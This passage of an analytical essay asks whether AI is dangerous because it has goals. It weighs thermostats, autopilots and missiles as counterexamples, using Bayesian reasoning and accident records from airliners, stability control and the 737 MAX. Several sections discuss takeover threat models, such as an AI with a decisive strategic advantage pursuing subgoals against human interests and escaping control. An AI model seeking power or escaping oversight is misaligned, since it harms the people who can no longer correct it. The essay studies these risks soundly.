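3. Therefore goals alone do not make a technology dangerous.
4. Therefore, if AI is dangerous, the danger comes from the breadth of its goals and the generality of its competence.

The breadth of a goal depends on how many variables, how large a region and how long a time it covers, and on whether a system can ever fully meet it. Generality of competence is the range of situations in which a system can act effectively and the range of means it can use to do so.

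Some of the people who worry most about AI accept that controllers have goals. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* treats "machines can't have goals" as a myth and gives a heat-seeking missile as a counterexample. The simplest explanation of the missile's flight is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and a person it was chasing would not be comforted to know that it isn't conscious. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, and includes thermostats. He also points out that control theorists minimise a cost function much as AI researchers have their systems maximise a reward. In both fields, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it.

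The guided missile is an awkward example of a safe machine, since its purpose is to destroy things. If the premise that controllers have been safe covers missiles, "safe" has to mean something like "under its operators' control" rather than "harmless".

The step to the third line is valid, because one safe machine with a goal is enough to show that goals do not always bring danger. A thermostat even makes a heater safer in one respect, since a heater without one keeps running when the room is already too hot.

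The last step does not follow from the others. Besides breadth and generality, controllers and general AI agents differ in features such as planning, learning, authority and speed. The premises would therefore equally support the conclusion that the danger comes from goals plus planning. They are also compatible with AI being no danger at all. Singling out breadth and generality requires further evidence, such as cases where those two features change while the others stay the same.

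### Four claims about goals

The sentence "AI is dangerous because it has goals" can express several claims, and a safe thermostat is evidence against only some of them.

| Claim | Does a safe thermostat refute it? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine with goals is dangerous | Yes | A safe machine with goals |
| No past technology had goals | Yes, if holding a setpoint counts as having a goal | A past machine with goals |
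| Only machines with goals can pose this kind of danger | No | A machine without goals that poses it |
| Goals are dangerous in combination with something else | No | A safe machine that has goals and the other ingredient |

Oxygen illustrates the difference. Oxygen alone does not cause fires, since a room full of air does not catch fire by itself. But an ordinary house fire needs oxygen, and oxygen is dangerous in combination with fuel and a spark. Rooms that have not caught fire do not disprove either of these facts.

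"This kind of danger" has to mean something narrower than harm, because a nuclear weapon has no goals and can kill millions. The claim that goals are necessary is plausible only for the danger that Vold and Harris call new, in which a machine works against people who can no longer control it.

Careful writers on AI risk tend to claim that goals are dangerous when combined with other things, such as great capability. The argument that Vold and Harris reconstruct has four premises: people could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligence, they might not be able to control it, its intelligence would not determine its goals, and AI systems are likely to converge on subgoals that conflict with human interests. A thermostat has no strategic advantage over anybody, so its safety contradicts none of these premises. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024),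 in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe a danger from systems that pursue goals and are highly capable at the tasks that bring power. A commenter on *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a post about an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says more bluntly that an agent is dangerous if it has a long-term goal that is not exactly what people want and can outthink all of humanity.

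A similar argument, based on competence instead of goals, is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, lists this among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". A calculator has great skill at one task but no goal, and a thermostat has a goal but very little skill, so the safety of both is compatible with any view about a machine that has a goal and great general skill.

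AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that improves at games by playing against itself, comes closer to testing the combination, because it plans ahead and plays to win. But Vold and Harris observe that it does not excel in a domain that matters for control, and that it has too little capacity to change the real world.

People are a better test than thermostats, since they have goals and can pursue them in many different ways. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that a person asked to fetch coffee does not begin to accumulate the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. This is evidence against the idea that every intelligent agent with a goal will seek power. The evidence is limited because people who fetch coffee also care about many other things, and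 they would have little chance of seizing the world's resources if they tried. Bales and colleagues add that some people in history did threaten large parts of humanity.

### How much the word "goal" includes

Someone who maintains that AI differs from past technology because it has goals must decide how much the word includes, and faces a dilemma.

In a thin sense of "goal", such as the cybernetic one, any system that steers by feedback has a goal. Thermostats certainly have goals in this sense, and AI agents may well have them too. Some past technology therefore had goals, so a lack of goals cannot explain why thermostats were safe.

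In a thick sense, a system has a goal only if it can plan flexibly, which means predicting what different actions would lead to, comparing the results, and finding another route when the first is blocked. Thermostats and missiles with a fixed guidance law can't do this, so the claim about past technology is true of them. But flexible planning is a kind of competence. Saying that AI is dangerous because it has thick goals therefore means that it is dangerous because it has an aim and the skill to pursue it in many situations. People who cite thermostats as a counterexample have no reason to disagree, because they reach the same conclusion.

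Harari's description mixes the two senses. A thermostat turns on the heating without anyone's approval, so in a thin sense it makes decisions by itself. But it does not learn or invent anything, and those are the parts of his description that separate AI from a thermostat.

Some definitions of a goal are so demanding that AI systems have no goals either. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) quotes Harari and replies that AI is a tool. Margaryan argues that agents act with forethought and intention, and regulate and reflect on themselves, which machines cannot currently do. Forethought is the least convincing of these differences, because AI agents now carry out plans with many steps. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo sets a stricter condition in his interview with Quanta Magazine. A machine would care about its survival only if it had to maintain itself, with parts that depended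 on one another and on their surroundings and would otherwise fail. A language model does not meet this condition, because what it writes does not affect whether it continues to exist.

If Margaryan or Di Paolo is right about what goals or agency require, AI systems lack them, as thermostats do, and again there is no contrast with past technology. The claim therefore needs a definition of "goal" that excludes thermostats and includes AI agents. Flexible planning is a natural candidate, but it requires competence, so a definition based on it would include competence too.

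Even if only things with a stake in their own existence can have goals, that would not show that AI is safe either. A heat-seeking missile has no such stake, but it is dangerous to the person it follows. Mitchell thinks today's AI systems only appear to want to survive, but still warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage while merely playing a role.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds the same ambiguity in the main argument for AI risk. One claim in that argument is that AI systems will be goal-directed, partly because companies will pay for machines that bring about the results they ask for. Another is that most goals would be disastrous. The second claim holds if a system always chooses whatever best serves a single consistent set of preferences, since almost any resource could then be useful to it. But a company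 can get the results it wants from a system that is much less goal-directed than that. For instance, a very large collection of if-then rules could keep a house tidy without ever searching for strange new ways to do it.

Grace describes a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat, followed by one with a better rule for adjusting the heat, and then one that also controls the windows intelligently. Far along is a system that upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 °F (20 °C). Every machine on the spectrum has the same goal, so having a goal cannot explain why the last one is alarming. Grace suspects that a single spectrum is too simple, because a system could evaluate its options consistently without tending to make itself more consistent.

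The post *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* raises a related complaint about inferring goals from behaviour. When a commenter described the dangers of an AI with the goal of building stadiums, the author replied that the post assumes only that the AI builds stadiums, not that building them is its goal.

### The defender's best answer

Russell's position avoids the dilemma because it does not depend on past machines having no goals. In a *New York Times* article, Russell (2019) includes autopilots among the machines that pursue a fixed objective, in their case minimising deviations from level flight. He explains that badly designed objectives did little serious harm until recently only because AI was not very smart and mostly stayed in the laboratory. A review from AI and Faith quotes him making a similar point, that giving machines objectives worked well while they were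 stupid and could not do much.

Russell also says that a fixed objective is acceptable only if people can specify what they want completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action. A thermostat can only run a heater, so a temperature comes close to a complete specification. An AI system that can send messages, spend money and write software has a far larger scope, and whoever writes its objective would have to anticipate everything it might do. On this view, we should expect thermostats to be safe, and their safety provides no reassurance about machines with more skill and more room to act.

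The defender can also explain why goals still deserve attention. Fire investigators usually blame the spark and not the oxygen, because the oxygen would have been there anyway. Similarly, if developers will make AI systems highly competent anyway, then whether those systems pursue goals may determine which of them are dangerous. Bales and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether developers can choose if a system pursues goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that goal pursuit is so useful for complex tasks that designers may build it in, or that it may emerge in training without anyone intending it. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. If Drexler is right, goals could distinguish dangerous AI systems from safe ones, even though they don't distinguish AI from thermostats.

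A defender who adopts this answer can no longer dismiss the history of technology simply by saying that "those machines had no goals", and must say which machines lacked which ingredient.

AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, suspects that defenders will always find a relevant difference between AI and earlier machines. They can answer any historical case by imagining a future system capable enough to break the comparison, so no observation could ever count against them. The criticism is fair to anyone who decides that "goal" meant flexible planning only after hearing about thermostats. It is less fair to Russell, who named competence and scope years earlier and inferred from them that fixed objectives should do more harm as the machines pursuing them become more capable. He believes this has already begun with social media algorithms that maximise clicks by manipulating people's preferences.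 Researchers can test that claim and might find it false.

### Which past cases to count

The dispute over thermostats is partly about reference classes, the groups of past cases whose records people use to estimate the risk of a new case. AI belongs to many groups with different records, including technology, software, machines with goals and intelligent agents.

*The technology bucket error*, a July 2023 essay, argues that "all technology" is a poor class to use for predicting what AI will do. The class contains ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which share little except that people made them using some knowledge of the world. The essay suggests that "weapon" or "alien mind" might describe AI just as accurately, and either would lead to a different forecast.

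A commenter on the essay defended the broad class, arguing that more cases give a better estimate and that choosing a narrower class relies on knowledge about future AI that nobody has yet.

The first half of this defence is true only if the additional cases resemble the new one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such estimates, makes the problem visible. If n cases have passed without a disaster, and each had the same unknown chance of one, the rule gives the next case a chance of

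1 / (n + 2)

Under the rule, a class with 998 clean cases gives an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, and a class with 8 gives 1 in 10. Adding 990 hair clips to the smaller class would cut its estimate a hundredfold without adding any information about AI. The rule assumes that every case carries the same risk, but the dispute is about whether AI carries the same risk as thermostats.

Feedback controllers have goals, the feature that some people blame for the danger from AI. Their record is therefore a fair test of whether goals are dangerous by themselves, and a better one than the record of all technology. It is a poor basis for estimating the total risk from AI, because controllers lack most of the other features that people have blamed.

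Harari uses a different comparison when he warns about AI agents. At Davos, according to Digital Watch, he likened them to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a fifth-century British king invited to fight his enemies, and who then took over the country. Mercenaries have broad goals and general competence, which thermostats lack. But their ambitions and loyalties come from evolution and upbringing, and AI systems get their aims in a different way.

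No reference class is free of such differences, so at some point the argument has to rest on mechanisms. A commenter on AgentMa's post argues, for example, that electricity, television and the internet not automating all intellectual work is weak evidence about AI, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do it. Another argument on Russell's list, that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will, is likewise only as strong as the reason for thinking that future machines will resemble past ones.

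*The technology bucket error* also mentions that if a technology had destroyed the planet, nobody would be left to count the case. The absence of past extinctions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Smaller accidents leave witnesses, so the record of controllers is better evidence about harm on that scale.

### Three hypotheses compared by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a safe record should change someone's mind. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. Its posterior probability is that prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses.

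In the example below, three hypotheses start out equally likely, and the evidence is that feedback controllers have a safe record. The probabilities in the third column are illustrative. If goals alone are dangerous, so many machines with goals should have caused disasters, and a safe record has a probability of only 0.01. If danger also requires general competence, a safe record is very likely but not certain, because some controllers might have been general enough to cause trouble.

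| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the safe record | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals alone are dangerous | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Danger needs goals plus generality | 33.3% | 0.90 | 48.4% |
| There is no danger | 33.3% | 0.95 | 51.1% |

The safety record practically eliminates the hypothesis that goals alone are dangerous. It barely separates "no danger" from "goals plus generality", because safe thermostats are likely under both. The record has a probability of 0.95 under the first and 0.90 under the second, so it favours "no danger" by only about 1.06 to 1. Raising that ratio to 20 to 1 would take 56 independent records of the same strength. More thermostats would not provide independent evidence, because they are safe for the same reasons as the existing ones.

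How much this evidence changes a person's concern depends on their priors. With equal priors on the three hypotheses, the probability of some danger falls from 67% to 49%, because one of the two dangerous hypotheses is almost eliminated. A person who agrees with Russell would have given that hypothesis no weight from the start. If they split their belief equally between the other two, their probability of danger would fall only from 50% to 48.6%.

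By the same calculation, safe controllers cannot establish that generality is what makes goals dangerous. If danger instead required goals plus planning, or goals plus authority, the probability of the safe record would still be about 0.90. The record therefore doesn't change the odds of either hypothesis relative to "goals plus generality".

The figure of 0.01 is the most open to challenge, because controllers are not a random sample of possible machines with goals. Engineers test their designs and discard the dangerous ones. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel makes a related point about prediction. Most possible ways to arrange an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but it would be a mistake to expect aeroplanes with open windows, because the process that produces aeroplanes selects against them. He is criticising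 the argument that AI will probably be dangerous because most possible goals are. The same kind of selection could give controllers a good safety record even if goals were dangerous by themselves. If it raises the probability of a safe record from 0.01 to 0.2, the posterior for "goals alone are dangerous" rises from 0.5% to about 10%, and those for the other two hypotheses fall to 44% and 46%.

The figure also depends on how dangerous goals are supposed to be. Suppose that each controller had a chance p of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. The probability that a million years of combined operation would pass without one is

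(1 − p)<sup>1,000,000</sup>

The probability of a clean record of that length is 0.01 if p is about 4.6 in a million, and about 0.90 if p is one in ten million. A safe record can therefore rule out a large danger from goals alone long before it can rule out a very small one. The smallest danger it can rule out depends on how many controllers have run, for how long, and which accidents count against them.

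## What counts as safe, and what the record shows

A device's record can be called safe because the device causes few accidents per use, because it has never caused a catastrophe, or because its users have always been able to stop it. A technology can meet one of these standards and fail another. Cars kill people every day, though no car has endangered a whole country. A nuclear arsenal capable of destroying a country can go decades without an accident.

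### Three tests for four families

The test of few accidents needs a rate, the number of accidents divided by the number of uses. Airlines log every flight, which provides a usable count of uses for autopilots. Nobody records how many hours household thermostats run, and after a house fire it may be hard to tell whether the thermostat, the boiler or the wiring was at fault. Thermostats probably do pass the test, but the evidence is everyday experience rather than a measured rate. Industrial controllers vary too much for a single rate to be very useful, because the same faulty level controller might spill water in one plant and a toxic liquid in another.

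Guided missiles cannot pass this test, because they kill by design. A high number of deaths per launch means that they work.

Whether a family passes the test of catastrophic harm depends on the threshold. If a catastrophe means millions of deaths, the scale that worries many writers on AI, none of the four families has caused one. The 31 fatal accidents listed for 2016 to 2025 in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) killed 1,181 people. An autopilot's clean record on this test is largely due to its limited authority, since it can endanger only the people on board and those near the crash. The worst chemical-plant accidents have killed thousands, so industrial plants would fail if the threshold were that low, although a controller was not necessarily to blame. A missile's capacity for harm depends on its warhead, which people choose.

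The test of escape is about the loss of control that Vold and Harris call new. Residents can switch off a thermostat, pilots can disconnect an autopilot, and plant operators can run a process by hand. These interventions sometimes come too late or fail for a while, but losing control of a device for a few minutes is different from being unable to regain it.

Guided missiles count as safe only under a loose definition. Once a missile that homes by itself is launched, its users may have no way to call it back. It has not escaped, since they knowingly gave up that power when they fired, and its flight soon ends anyway. But many missiles would fail a test that required users to be able to stop the device at any moment.

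### Airliners

The best accident figures come from airliners. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, published in February 2026, covers most commercial jets that carry more than 40 passengers and sorts them into four generations by technology. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays, navigation computers and warnings of approaching terrain. The fourth began in 1988 with the Airbus A320 and introduced fly-by-wire, in which computers process the pilot's commands and send electrical signals to the control surfaces.

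Fly-by-wire allowed the computers to keep the aircraft within safe limits, a function called flight envelope protection. On Airbus aircraft, the computers limit the pitch and bank angles, the speed, the load on the structure and the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a pilot pulls the nose up too far, the computers intervene to prevent a stall. These protections are feedback controllers that act near a limit instead of holding a single setpoint, and they can overrule a human. They survive any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them.

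Commercial jets made about 35.2 million flights in 2025, and fourth-generation jets made around 21 million of them. These jets have made more than 293 million flights since 1988. From 1958 to 2025, their average rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight was 91% lower than that of third-generation jets. Loss of control was the biggest cause of fatal accidents across all jets in the last 20 years.

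The table gives Airbus' rates for the ten years to 2025. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

| Accidents per million flights, 2016–2025 | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, from loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fatal, from flying a controllable aircraft into terrain, water or an obstacle | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fatal, all causes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
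| Hull losses, all causes | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Every generation has had some form of autopilot, so these figures compare aircraft that have some controllers with aircraft that have more, including controllers that can override the pilot.

The reduction has grown to 91% over time. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017) put it at 75%. Fourth-generation aircraft had made 148 million flights by the end of 2016, and the total has since almost doubled without another fatal loss of control. If the third generation's average had stayed the same, those additional flights alone would have roughly halved the fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents and brought the reduction to about 87%.

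The comparison is observational. Fourth-generation aircraft tend to be newer designs, and they may fly for different airlines, on different routes and with differently trained crews. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture, as well as technology, for the long decline in accidents. The 91% figure also combines different periods, and more than half of fourth-generation flights took place in the last ten years, when flying was safer in general. The rates in the table avoid that problem because they cover the same decade for both generations, but the other differences remain.

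Boeing's figures suggest that those differences matter. The 737-300, -400 and -500, from the 1980s, have had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, while the 737-600 to -900, from the late 1990s, have had 0.08. Airbus puts both groups in the third generation, and neither has fly-by-wire envelope protection, so something else must explain why the later group's rate is less than a third of the earlier group's. The original A320 family, which has the protection, has had 0.07, almost the same as the later 737s. Boeing's rates combine all kinds of accident, so they do not contradict the claim about loss of control, but they are a reason not to credit envelope protection with the whole gap in fatal accidents.

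Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. It counts the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in the third generation. This fits its definition, because the MAX lacks fly-by-wire envelope protection, but it also means that the type's two fatal crashes are excluded from the fourth generation's record. The placement makes little difference to the comparison. Boeing's rate for the MAX implies about 7.4 million departures. If both crashes counted as loss of control in the fourth generation, that generation's rate for the decade would be about 0.012 per million flights, still a fifth of the third generation's 0.06.

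The definition of loss of control makes it harder to judge whether controllers are safe. Airbus excludes crashes caused mainly by the failure or malfunction of a system or component, and the 2017 edition explicitly counts software as a system. A crash in which a faulty controller pushed a sound aircraft towards the ground could therefore be missing from the category. Boeing's summary makes a similar distinction and lists the 2019 MAX crash in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people, under system failure. The rate for all fatal accidents is a better guide because it includes such crashes, and by that measure the fourth generation's advantage is 71%.

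Even that rate is incomplete, because both manufacturers exclude sabotage, military action and accidents that investigators have not yet classified. The largest omission is from June 2025, when an Air India Boeing 787, a fourth-generation aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off and killed 260 people. More than a year later, investigators had still not published a full report, according to *Indien* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de. Including the crash would add one to the roughly six fatal accidents that the published rate implies for the fourth generation over the decade.

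### Stability control in cars

Cars provide a record independent of aircraft manufacturers. Electronic stability control (ESC) acts when a car departs from the path the driver is steering. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, it automatically brakes individual wheels when the rear begins to spin out or the front begins to slide straight on. Many systems also adjust engine torque.

Researchers usually don't know how far cars with and without ESC have travelled, so they cannot calculate crashes per kilometre. Most use a method called induced exposure, which takes a kind of crash that ESC should not affect, such as being hit from behind, as a stand-in for time on the road. They then compute an odds ratio:

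(rollovers with ESC / rear-end crashes with ESC) / (rollovers without ESC / rear-end crashes without ESC)

Suppose that cars with ESC had 30 rollovers and 100 rear-end crashes, while similar cars without it had 100 of each. The odds ratio would be 0.3, which researchers would report as a 70% reduction in rollovers. Many studies compare the same model before and after the manufacturer added ESC, so that differences between models do not distort the result.

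af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, combined the published studies of cars and light trucks.

| Kind of crash | Samples | Odds ratio (confidence interval) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollovers | 20 | 0.303 (0.228–0.403) | 70% |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | 8 | 0.555 (0.485–0.636) | 45% |
| All police-reported crashes | 16 | 0.820 (0.779–0.864) | 18% |

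The effect is largest for the crashes that ESC was built to prevent. An earlier NHTSA analysis of data from 1997 to 2009 found smaller effects across all crashes. Cars with ESC were 5% less likely to be in any police-reported crash and 23% less likely to be in a fatal one. For light trucks and vans, the reductions were 7% and 20%.

af Wåhlberg and Dorn doubt that ESC deserves all the credit. Careful drivers may have been more likely to buy cars with it while it was still an optional extra, and they would have crashed less anyway. Drivers may also take more risks once they trust the system. The studies disagreed with one another by more than chance would explain, and those that matched car models found reductions about 14 percentage points larger than those that did not. Too few studies reported enough detail to determine the cause.

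In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023) also compared US fatal crash trends from 1991 to 2021 with what the earlier estimates predicted as ESC spread through the fleet. Fatal crashes of the relevant kinds were already declining before ESC arrived, and declined more slowly afterwards. The researchers detected no effect on fatal single-vehicle crashes, and the effect on rollovers was at most two-thirds of previous estimates.

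National trends could have hidden a real benefit, because many other things about cars, roads and drivers changed over those thirty years. Comparisons of matched models are better at isolating the effect of ESC, but they can't rule out differences between the people who bought the cars. ESC probably prevents many rollovers, since even the sceptical study's results are consistent with a large effect. Its benefit for other fatal crashes is less certain. Neither kind of study suggests that giving a computer control of the brakes made cars more dangerous overall.

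### What a clean record can rule out

The fourth generation's decade without a fatal loss of control does not prove that the risk is zero. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If each flight has the same small probability p of an accident, independently of the others, the probability of no accidents in n flights is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−np</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which a clean record over n trials would have only a 5% chance. Setting e<sup>−np</sup> equal to 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided that n was above 30. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate as high as about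 1 in 100.

To apply it to airliners, one needs the number of fourth-generation flights in the last decade. The 2017 edition of the Airbus analysis implies about 132 million by the end of 2015. Subtracting that from 293 million leaves about 161 million. The figure is approximate, because Airbus revises its flight data every year and has added a few aircraft types. The bound is then

3 / 161,000,000 ≈ 0.019 per million flights

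or about one fatal loss of control in 54 million flights. At the traffic of 2025, that would still allow one such crash every two and a half years.

The gap between the generations is unlikely to be due to luck. At the third generation's rate of 0.06 per million, 161 million flights would be expected to produce nearly ten fatal losses of control, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 16,000. This calculation does not show whether envelope protection, newer airframes or better training produced the gap.

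The bound applies to the next flight only if that flight is like the ones already counted. Fourth-generation flights are fairly alike, with certified aircraft, licensed pilots and regular maintenance. But they may not be independent, because thousands of aircraft may run the same software. A flaw in that software that appears only in rare conditions could stay hidden for millions of flights and then affect many aircraft at once.

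A new design can differ from its predecessors in a way that affects safety. The 737-600 to -900 had 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures, while the MAX that followed has had 0.27. The MAX figure comes from two crashes in 7.4 million flights, which are too few to show by statistics alone that it is more dangerous, since the older rate would produce two or more crashes in that many flights about one time in eight. But the older aircraft did not have the MAX's new flight-control software, so no number of safe flights by them could have tested it.

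The same limit applies even more strongly to a general AI agent. The 161 million flights give no upper bound on its risk, because n has to be the number of tasks done by that agent or a very similar one. If the agent had completed 10,000 tasks without a disaster, the rule would give an upper bound of 1 in 3,333 per task, and only for similar tasks under similar conditions.

We can also learn about a risk without counting past cases. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that when an event has never happened, analysts should use everything else they know about it and not rely on a cautious upper bound. For the test of escape, we learn more from knowing how a thermostat works than from any count of thermostats. An ordinary thermostat cannot stop a resident from cutting its power, and that was as clear when engineers built the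 first one as it is now.

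## How feedback controllers have caused harm

Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too high. With the dial at 20 °C, the thermostat holds the room at 17 °C. The sensor then reads 20 °C, so the measured error is zero and the device registers no fault.

A thermostat that holds its reading closer to the target passes more of its sensor's error on to the room. In the room described earlier, proportional control alone would hold 18 °C with an accurate sensor and 15.3 °C with the faulty one, a drop of 2.7 degrees. With the integral term added, the temperature drops by the sensor's full three-degree error, from 20 °C to 17 °C.

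A second thermometer would reveal the fault, because the two would disagree by three degrees, but it would not show which one was wrong. With a third, the controller could go by the majority.

### False measurements

In April 1975, an engineer on a daily round of the Amoco refinery in Texas City saw a gauge on a distillation tower reading 450 pounds per square inch. The tower normally ran at 290, and its design limit was 360. Oil & Gas Journal's *Averting dangers of automated controls* explains that a corrosion-inhibiting chemical had plugged the small opening through which the control system sensed the pressure. The controller regulated the pressure by adding steam to a boiler on the tower, but with the opening plugged, its actions no longer affected its reading, which broke the feedback loop. The same chemical had plugged the relief valve, which should have opened at 320. The engineer discovered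 the fault only by happening to look at a separate gauge.

A false reading also led to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft carried software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to Albright (2019), the MAX's larger engines would have made it unstable in some rare conditions, and Boeing relied on MCAS to counter this without applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training.

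MCAS sensed the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle was too high, the software turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Like the envelope protection on Airbus aircraft, it acted only near a limit. It was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019).

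Fortune (2018) reported that the captain's sensor on the Lion Air flight read more than 20 degrees higher than the co-pilot's. The aircraft had two flight computers, which took turns controlling its pitch. Code7700 explains that the active one had access to the other's data but was not allowed to use it, so MCAS acted on the faulty sensor alone. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance on one sensor among the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators identified.

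Pushing the nose down lowered both the true angle and the reading, but the reading stayed about 21 degrees too high. Suppose the software acted whenever the reading was above 12 degrees. The true angle would have had to fall to −9 degrees, with the air striking the wing from above, before the reading dropped below that threshold.

The pilots could interrupt a push with switches on their control columns that moved the same stabiliser, but using them also reset the software. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they let go, another push began. Each push could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and the stabiliser stayed where the last command had left it, so any movement the pilots didn't reverse accumulated, much as errors do in an integral term. If they reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree push, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees further towards nose-down after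 five pushes. The Lion Air captain countered more than 20 pushes and then handed control to the first officer. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

Another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier and landed safely. That crew did not understand what was happening either, because Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), a third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat seems to have been crucial. The crew stopped the pushes by using two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser's motor.

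The Ethiopian crew used the same switches to cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand against the force of the air on the tail. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing later redesigned the software to compare the readings from both sensors before it acts, as World of Aviation reported.

Turkish Airlines 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 after its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used that reading. It had been holding the speed the pilots selected, but when the aircraft started down the glide path with its flaps extended, the autothrottle switched to a mode called "retard flare" and cut the thrust to idle. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives,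 this mode normally begins only below 27 feet.

The autopilot was following the glide path, the radio beam that leads down to the runway, and as the aircraft slowed, it raised the nose to stay on the beam. This slowed the aircraft further. Dekker (2023), in a human-factors report on the Dutch Safety Board's website, describes an autothrottle carrying out a landing while the autopilot was still flying the aircraft. In its landing mode, the autothrottle no longer protected the aircraft from flying too slowly, and the crew had no warning light to show that the altimeter was wrong.

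Idle thrust looked right at first because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and it needed to slow down. In the timeline from AeroSafety World (2010), the throttles went to idle at about 10:24, at 2,000 feet. At 10:25:23, the speed fell below the crew's selected landing speed of 144 knots. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled them back to idle. By the time the captain had disconnected it and applied full thrust, the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. Nine people died and 120 were injured, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

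The Board blamed the crew as well as the altimeter. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the findings, the crew neglected or dismissed signs that they should have abandoned the approach. Pilots were supposed to catch the automation's errors, but on this approach a faulty automatic action looked the same as a correct one for about a minute.

### Wrong specifications

A sensor can also accurately measure the wrong thing. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter from a book on industrial accidents, describes a plant that relied on a water supply for firefighting. If the pressure dropped, an alarm sounded and staff brought in another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe kept its pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm was working, but it only detected low pressure, and its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

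Replacing the sensor would not have fixed this alarm, nor would it fix a hallway thermostat that controls the heating of a distant bedroom. In both cases the designers chose to measure a quantity that usually varies with the one they care about, and the device fails when the two no longer vary together.

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed. Its booklet *Out of control* (2003) keeps the analysis from the first edition of 1995, so all the incidents are more than 30 years old. The percentages below come from *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, a news item on the booklet, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from those percentages.

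| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

About 60% of the failures originated in specification or design, before the system started to operate. In these cases the engineers had built a system that would fail under certain conditions, however carefully the operators ran it.

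The sample of 34 incidents is too small to give precise percentages. Even if HSE had drawn the incidents at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share attributed to specification would run from about 29% to 61%. HSE instead chose cases that would teach lessons, which may favour failures with a clear and avoidable cause. The percentages also cover only systems that failed, so they do not measure how often control systems fail.

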